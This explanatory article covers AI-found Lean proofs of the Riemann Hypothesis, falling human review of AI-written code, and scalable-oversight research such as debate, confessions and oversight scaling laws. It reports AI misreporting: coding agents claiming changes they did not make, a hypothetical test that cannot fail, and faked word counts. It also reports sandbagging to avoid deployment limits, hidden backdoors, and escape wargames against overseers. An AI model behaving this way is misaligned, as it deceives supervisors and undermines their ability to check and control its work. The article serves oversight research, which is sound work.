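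Lean is a full programming language, so a proof file could also, in principle, contain malicious code that interferes with the check. The two organisations therefore tested an exported copy that contained only the proof and could not run any code. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people built the library independently and got the same exported file.

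The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy to trust because it was written before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added it to Mathlib, along with the zeta function. Alpöge's code proves that statement, so he could not have chosen a definition that made the problem easier, whether by accident or on purpose. Sutherland used a comparison tool to confirm that the code proves the five intended statements. He also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A subtly wrong version of the hypothesis would probably not imply them.

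Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof. Shared blind spots are a smaller concern here than when the same model writes and reviews a program, because the AI only ran the checking programs and did not judge the proof itself. Rubinstein has published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks, and others got the same result.

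By the end of November, people had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported no documented error that would undermine the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised it. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication. Passing Lean's check is not enough on its own, and Alpöge has yet to write the paper.

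### From checked to understood

Mathematicians and AI systems have begun to turn the code into something people can follow. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions they had made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be more readable, while the other has about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked the shorter one and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

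Lean makes this kind of rewriting safe. Kim and Lee's translator could drop a needed step without penalty, but if Claude had dropped one, Lean's kernel would have rejected the new version. An AI can therefore cut and rearrange a formal proof freely, as long as the statements stay the same.

The result is still hard to read. At 40 lines a page, even the shortest version would fill about 1,900 pages, and Lean code is much harder to follow than ordinary mathematical writing. An English explanation would help, but Lean can't check one.

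Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof for the original zeta function, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second draft is 265 pages and incomplete. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from a single inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses. The guide doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, but it identifies what it takes from the Lean code, so readers can see where the English argument stops. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has no comparable list of the places where it differs from its Lean proof, so Bastounis and colleagues had to look for them.

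Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, try to cover the proof step by step. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has completed an independent review. They may well be accurate, but Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't show that they are.

The broad outline of the proof is becoming clearer. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a sequence of transformations and, Hindustan Times reports, credits Claude with finding the right length for the sequence. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't themselves be very large. Together, these two constraints lead to the 1/2 in the hypothesis. This outline gives an outsider some sense of the idea, but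 an expert would need to understand far more to find a mistake or use the method elsewhere.

On November 29, Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof to a wider class of functions. Its code compiles but relies on three axioms beyond the standard ones, each representing a theorem from the literature that nobody has proved in Lean for this purpose. Axiom Math declared all three, and an independent check found no others. People still have to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems, because a small error in any of them could make the result worthless, but they have only three statements to read.

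Checking that a written proof matches a formal one can also take a long time for less famous results. Alpöge found, with the help of AI, an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI proved a version of the result in Lean. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof made people confident in the statement, but that efforts to digest Alpöge's proof and connect it to the formal one "have just begun".

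By contrast, Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spent twelve years on his own proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without any AI. He wrote the 940-page manuscript for people to read, and it has no Lean version. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Masullo says it is far from ready. Experts will have to read it to find out whether it is right, which could take years, but if they succeed they will also understand why.

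Only some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with Lean proofs. Readers of the others have no computer check to rely on and no human author who can explain the argument, so they have to check every step themselves. The manuscripts may not be written in a way that helps them do this.

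## AI-written code and the reports that come with it

Most AI-written code comes without a formal proof, so the people responsible for it need another reason to accept it. Traditionally, a colleague read new code before the team accepted it. Models now write most of the new code at AI companies, and some researchers there say they hardly read it any more.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair guide to how much more code there is to read. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar shares from executives at other AI companies, with 75% of new code at Google and 80% at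 OpenAI. Other software companies seem to be well behind. Fortune (2026) put Microsoft's share at about 30%, though that figure dated from April 2025.

None of these figures shows how much of the code anyone reads. Google says its engineers approve the AI-written code, but they could do that without reading it closely.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam mentions in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that he was an early developer of Lean, so he presumably takes checking seriously. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. He said, "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what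 I've been up to anymore".

These remarks come from only three people, and the companies' own statistics don't show how typical they are. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counted as a success if a Claude model judged that the agent had clearly done the task without needing corrections. People may be correcting Claude less because it makes fewer mistakes, or because they aren't looking as closely.

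### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues looked for better evidence in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations, and compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. For each merged change, they checked whether anyone other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks. They also counted people's comments on particular lines of code, capped at 20 per reviewer so that a few long arguments wouldn't distort the average.

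To identify AI-written changes, researchers searched for traces such as an agent's signature, an agent's account name or a label like "codex/". By spring 2026, about 17% of pull requests had such traces.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
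| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.)

The number of comments per line has fallen by more than half, partly because reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change and partly because the changes got longer. Bodkin and colleagues take the fall as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers are still putting in effort, but it hasn't kept pace with the amount of code.

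Comments are also a rough measure of how much reviewers read. A reviewer may read every line of a good change and have nothing to say, or leave the small points to an AI reviewer. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. Since many AI tools leave no trace, the "no trace" column must contain some AI-written code, which may be one reason the two groups look so similar.

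The steepest drop was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so part of the drop comes from newer projects joining the sample. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check how much of these accounts' code AI had written. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' private work, where there is probably much more AI-written code.

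### When the description doesn't match the code

A reviewer who opens a pull request first sees a description of the change. If an agent wrote the code, it usually wrote the description too, and a hurried reviewer may read little else.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. A program gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

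score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

"Scope" is whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. "Files" is whether files of the kinds it mentions, such as tests, changed. "Task" is whether its wording suits the type of work, such as fixing a bug. The researchers called a description highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61.

They found 406 of these, or 1.7%. To test the score, two of the researchers had judged 600 descriptions by hand. The score flagged 55% of the descriptions they considered misaligned, and they agreed with 74% of its flags. If it did equally well on the full set, the true number would be closer to 550, or 2.4%. This is a rough estimate, because the 600 weren't a simple random sample.

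The score also doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose a company's sales export is so slow that it hits a 30-second time limit and fails. An agent raises the limit to five minutes, adds a test that can never fail, and writes "Fixed slow export and added a test." The export is as slow as before, but the description could score a perfect 1 because it suits a small change, a test file did change, and the wording suits a bug fix. The score can't flag a description just for hiding the size of a change either, because the total can't fall below 0.7 if the other two parts are perfect.

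The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the main problem was a claim about changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

Many claims about changes that are missing from the code may come from unfinished drafts, although these claims sound the most alarming. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Anyone who opens an empty change is unlikely to be fooled by it, but an omission is harder to notice, as it is in summaries of agent logs.

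Developers merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, so it doesn't show that reviewers usually catch bad descriptions. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and developers merged 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, they merged 62% of the inconsistent pull requests and 82% of the rest. Inconsistent pull requests also received fewer comments, an average of 0.37 against 0.64, which fits abandoned drafts better than it fits reviewers exposing false claims.

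Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance after adjusting for the agent, task type and size of the change. The study can't show how many merged changes were false acceptances, because good code can have a bad description.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of agents' descriptions. It used language models to measure how close descriptions were in meaning to the code, and agents scored slightly higher than people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure, 0.83 against 0.78 on another). But a description can be about the right subject and still be false. Gong and colleagues tried a similar measure, which flagged 60% of all the pull requests. Only 8% of the flagged descriptions in their hand-checked sample were misaligned.

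In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents described the individual steps of a change better than people (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity score) but summarised the whole change slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, but the pattern resembles the layered summaries of novels, which lost information at each level.

### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong

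People judge an agent's work partly by its description of the change, so training may reward the agent for making the work sound better than it is. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a separate report without this incentive. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after it answers. The confession lists everything the answer was supposed to do, including things the user expected but didn't say. It also assesses whether the answer did each of them and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

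During training, the answer receives its usual reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A second model grades the confession only on whether it is honest and complete, and this grade never affects the answer's reward. A model that cheats on a task can therefore gain extra reward by admitting it, without losing any of the reward for its answer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had succeeded. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. A reader can check this by counting the words. In the sales export example, a good confession would list "make the export faster" as an objective and state that the agent had only raised the time limit.

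Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that deceives one grader may still be honest with another, because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more on average. In the confession, the model could deny the trick and perhaps fool the grader half the time again. But if it points to the line of code with the trick, the grader can easily confirm it. Honesty earns more than denial as long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time.

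OpenAI tested this by having a weak model that was bad at counting words grade both answers and confessions. As training went on, the grader became worse at judging the answers, because the model being trained learned tricks like the false word counts. The trained model's confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting to nearly all its violations. This supports the argument, at least for violations that are easy to confirm once someone points them out.

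Kirchner and colleagues' training for checkability used the right answer to calculate every reward. Confession training doesn't need right answers or known violations, so developers could use it on tasks where nobody knows whether the model complied. The grader must then rely on the evidence in the confession, and that evidence will be weaker if the violation is hard to demonstrate.

### What confessions miss

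OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating and making things up. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all test cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. A supervisor needs to know the share of violations that go unreported, since she might accept those by mistake. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

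OpenAI says that almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to recognise its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the supervisor still doesn't find out about the mistakes. If a model wrongly concludes that its code handles time zones correctly, its confession will repeat the error. Confessions should work best for deliberate shortcuts, while critiques or tests are more likely to help with honest mistakes.

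One of the tests checked for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model learned that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues report that it seemed to confess less fully on this test after training. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did this to stay below the limit. A supervisor reading such a confession would know the answers were wrong but might think the model couldn't do better.

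The fixed format creates another gap, because a confession is organised around the instructions the model identifies and may leave out a problem that none of them covers. The agent that made a company's storage folder public while speeding up a sales report would confess to this only if it recognised "don't expose the company's files" as an unstated instruction. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer questions honestly without volunteering what people didn't think to ask. They suggest that the model's private reasoning is more likely to reveal surprises. In many of their early comparisons, another model was worse at detecting what had influenced an answer when it used the confession than when it used the reasoning, though those tests weren't designed for confessions.

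In these experiments, one model reports on its own work and another judges whether the report is accurate. The experiments don't measure whether supervisors who read confessions accept fewer wrong outputs. A long list of green ticks with one red cross might help a supervisor find the problem, or it might lead her to assume that everything else is fine.

### Learning to program with and without AI

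To use a confession or description well, a supervisor must know enough about the code to judge whether the report is complete and whether the problems matter. She may not gain that knowledge if AI does the programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment.

The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python every week. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, while the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

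The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The biggest gap was on debugging questions. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

People's scores varied a great deal with how they used the AI. Anthropic, which published a summary of the experiment, gives these averages:

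| How participants used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
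| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. But the top row suggests that AI-written code need not prevent understanding if people take the time to ask about it. The people in the bottom row learned the least, which is worrying because they were using the AI to check their code.

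A quiz given right after a short task is weak evidence about skills over several years. Experienced researchers may also lose less by delegating, since they already know how their systems work. Still, debugging is the skill a supervisor relies on most when a report is wrong, and the AI group did worst at it.

### Examining the people responsible

As one remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination, called a comprehension audit, for researchers who approve AI-written work. Nobody has run one yet, but the proposal is detailed.

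The auditors would ideally come from outside the company. They would work inside it for months and follow its projects. They would choose some pieces of work at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a team producing more code while writing fewer review comments. They would study a piece of work in advance, then call in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of up to about 90 minutes. Those people could use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

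The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does |

For each important subject, at least one person must be able to answer. No one has to know everything.

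Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with a fictional case that Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the leader says that the system leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore score higher than finished ones on tests it was never given. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the examination.

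After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated or serious failures would lead to wider measures, such as withdrawing earlier releases and suspending the unit's right to release anything. Individuals would not be punished, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

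In another fictional case, an engineer got an odd test result, reran the test under different conditions, got a normal result and reported only that one. He can describe possible causes of the odd result but can't justify excluding it. Bodkin and colleagues would still pass him in an audit because he understands what he did, but they would recommend more rigour. An audit can therefore pass work that is wrong, so it doesn't replace checks on the work itself.

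### Cost, cramming and what counts as enough

Comprehension audits would take a lot of skilled labour. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with 22 audits, and estimate that it would need about 1,000 hours from auditors (about 45 per audit) and 150 from the company's staff. These figures exclude the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. The burden on the company is small, but few people have the expertise to be auditors.

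Auditors could therefore examine only a small sample. If a share f of the company's work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one of 17 audits finds a failure is 99% if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, but only 58% if a twentieth would. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, and that auditors can improve the odds by following warning signs. Seventeen audits would still be unlikely to find one badly understood change among thousands.

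Staff might also cram before the examination or recite answers that an AI wrote for them. The short notice and follow-up questions, like the one about unfinished runs, are meant to prevent this. Auditors would also look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, such as notes from the time. These measures should make it harder to fake understanding of a large system. But a company racing its competitors has reasons to choose lenient auditors or pressure strict ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose independent auditors, a review board to oversee them and regular published reports, though they think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind all the competing companies.

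It is also unclear how much understanding is enough. Some people object that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so the proposal asks for only limited knowledge of a model's internal workings. It is stricter about ordinary code, but terms like "significant gap" leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature. In the trial, two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing grades, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

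Two auditors could agree on a grade and both miss the same gap, so agreement would show only that the grades are consistent. If a trial found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues say that the trial's results couldn't show which was true. A company could address this by adapting the planted flaws in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. It could ask a few volunteers to approve a change without reading it, and then see whether the auditors noticed.

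## When the AI is far more capable than its supervisor

Comprehension audits assume that people could understand AI-written work if they made the effort. That may stop being true if AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors. Researchers can't test aids directly under those conditions, so they rely on mathematical theory and on substitutes, such as weak AI models judging stronger ones, or chess, which machines already play far better than people.

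### What a limited judge can learn from two debaters

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, offers a theoretical reason for hope. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a program that can do only quick calculations, and asked which questions the program could settle with different kinds of help.

On its own, the program can settle only questions that are quick to answer. With a written proof to check, it can also confirm the answer to any question in NP, such as whether three colours are enough for a particular network. With two debaters, it can judge harder questions, such as whether any plan can survive every possible objection. One debater proposes a plan, the other raises the strongest objection, and the program considers only that plan and that objection, whereas a written proof might have to answer every objection in turn.

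Each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. If debates can grow longer as questions do, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose one debater claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must then say how many are below 512 and how many are above. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and her opponent points to it. She then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. No computer could finish counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰, but a debate about their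 number would take only 333 rounds.

The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for all these problems, the amount she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed amount of reading.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. To know which half of the range contains the false count, the honest debater has to count the primes itself. For the primes below 10¹⁰⁰, the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10⁵⁰ steps. The results also assume that the judge always gets the final small question right. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and say that tests are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

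### Mistakes that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that arose when people tried debate with human debaters and human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew contained a mistake that neither could find.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody has found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. He divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if she could reliably tell which, she could keep halving the range until she found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that.

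The same thing can happen with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest debater knows where the mistake is, she can lead the judge to it in 10 rounds by choosing the half that contains it each time. If she has to guess, she reaches it in about one in 1,000 debates. A judge who checks 10 steps at random finds it 1% of the time, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it.

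Random checks work much better when a wrong conclusion requires many mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 10 checks would find at least one mistake 40% of the time, and 60 checks would find one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough, or robust enough, that random checks would expose it if it were wrong.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which someone suspects a mistake. A dishonest debater could then defeat any long, correct argument by saying that it must be wrong somewhere. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees one debater defending it and another who objects but can't say where it fails, and almost every step she checks will be right.

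With RSA-2048, the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable explanation for the physics questions they studied, such as ones about an iceberg or a ball on a string. They describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument. He picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually he is either defending something true or has made several false assumptions, from which he can argue for almost anything.

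Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

In complexity theory, this problem removes most of the benefit of a second debater. If the debaters can do only quick calculations, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks. In practice, debate might still help a judge with arguments that are too long for her to read, if they are short enough for the AI to search thoroughly during training. A formal proof avoids the problem because a computer checks every step, but people make most important decisions on grounds that nobody can formalise.

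### Making the prover find the error

An experienced programmer reviewing a colleague's code may suspect a bug without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which that suspicion is enough. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only judges how probable each claim is and never has to find a mistake.

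1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right. The prover's first reward is larger if the estimator thinks the answer is likely.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims that would establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If these probabilities don't fit the earlier figure, the prover earns a reward for having named the right direction, or pays a penalty for having named the wrong one.
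5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's figure was from the truth and whether the prover named the right direction.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover's argument has 1,000 steps, arranged as ten parts with ten sections of ten steps each. One step is wrong, and nobody knows which. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false, just as a quick test shows that RSA-2048 has factors. It can give these figures:

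| Claim | Estimated chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| The whole argument | 0% |
| Any one of the ten parts | 90% |
| Any one section | 99% |
| Any one step | 99.9% |

The estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other, because exactly one part must be wrong and each part is equally likely to be wrong. The person who judges the last step will probably find that it is right, as the estimator predicted. To gain anything on average, the prover would have to know which probabilities were too high or too low, and it doesn't know where the mistake is either. The dishonest side therefore loses if it can't find an error in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in ordinary debate the honest side loses if it can't find the flaw.

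However, a dishonest estimator could give the same figures for a correct argument. The honest prover would know that every figure was too low, but the last one would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rules make rewards grow from round to round, so the honest prover still comes out slightly ahead. Developers might have to run about 1,000 debates before training could detect the difference.

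Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments that don't depend too heavily on any single claim, a condition they call stability. Suppose each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The paper's example is deciding whether most studies of a drug found it effective. If 8 of 12 did, overturning two of those eight would remove the majority. In the worst case, exactly two of the eight always fail, so each has a 25% chance of failing but the conclusion always changes, which makes ρ 4. For an argument with 12 claims that must all be right, ρ is 12. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds, so three rounds would take about 64 debates for the drug studies and 1,728 for the 12-claim argument.

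An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the judge can't tell it from an obfuscated one. The method therefore rejects some correct outputs to avoid accepting wrong ones. This most obviously affects mathematical proofs, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using their method for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

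The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training would find it. The procedure for constructing one requires knowing the true answers. The estimator may also need far more computing power than the prover if each claim has many parts. The upper limit on that computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts, which is over a billion for ten parts. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also assumes that the person's verdict on the last claim is correct, although people make systematic errors.

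An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of the researchers later found and fixed. The mistake shows how easily experts can overlook a flaw in a long argument, although the proof wasn't an obfuscated argument, since the flaw could be found. The researchers have not yet tested the method on AI models.

### Weak models judging strong ones

Other researchers have used weak AI models as judges to measure what happens when the judge is less capable than the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater or consultant and four models of varying ability as judges. They tested nine sets of questions, including mathematics, programming and logic. In three sets, only the debaters and consultants could see an article containing the answer, as in the experiments with human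 judges. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters and consultants and differed only in ability.

| Type of question | Debate compared with one consultant | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better | Better, but worse than letting the judge read the article |
| Text, nothing hidden | Better | Little or no benefit |
| Text and images, nothing hidden | Better | No significant difference |

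It was easy for debate to do better than one consultant, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The results for questions with nothing hidden were disappointing, and they are more relevant to a supervisor whose AI reasons better than she does.

The results on the text questions with nothing hidden also depended on which model was the judge. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with one, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. A judge may gain from a debate only if it is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. If so, debate could stop helping people once AI becomes too capable for them to follow, though four models are too few to establish this pattern.

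Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges were about equally convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

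Overall accuracy does not show this benefit. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with a single consultant than with a debate, because the consultant was usually right and the judges usually believed it. A supervisor who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might still prefer the debate.

More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate when the article was hidden, but there was no clear trend when nothing was hidden. Arguing for the truth was generally easier, but this advantage didn't reliably grow as debaters became more persuasive. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, so they may have been worse at defending wrong answers than a model trained to win debates would be.

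### Oversight at a gap of 400 points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap grows. They borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another. If the overseer has a rating of G and the AI trying to get past it has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

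An overseer with the same rating as the AI has a 50% chance, one rated 400 points lower has 9%, and one rated 800 points lower has 1%.

A model can be generally capable but bad at a particular game, so the researchers gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in four games. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time.

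The researchers also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Oversight is easier across a smaller gap, but every link has to succeed. Five links that each succeed 90% of the time give a 59% chance overall. For each game, the researchers estimated how likely a chain with the best number of links was to succeed across a total gap of 400 points.

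| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a story about an AI company | 9.4% |

At this gap, judges in debate did less than two percentage points better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, even though debate looks far safer than the other games.

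The relationship between ratings and general ability was more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, and advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

In the backdoor game, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but they weren't better at hiding them. An estimate based on that trend may therefore be too pessimistic for models that already program reliably. It could also be too optimistic, because the backdoors were in short programs and often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread over many files.

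The wargame is the hardest to interpret. The AI and its overseer each proposed actions, and another model decided what happened. An AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The model deciding the outcomes also tended to reuse story details. In 12% of the games, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma.

All four percentages also depend on the trends continuing in a straight line, so they are poor estimates of the chance of controlling a real AI. They do suggest that the same gap in general ability can matter much more for some kinds of oversight than for others.

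### Learning from chess programs

Chess programs have played better than people since the computer Deep Blue's match against world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Chess is therefore a good setting for testing whether people can learn from a machine much better than they are.

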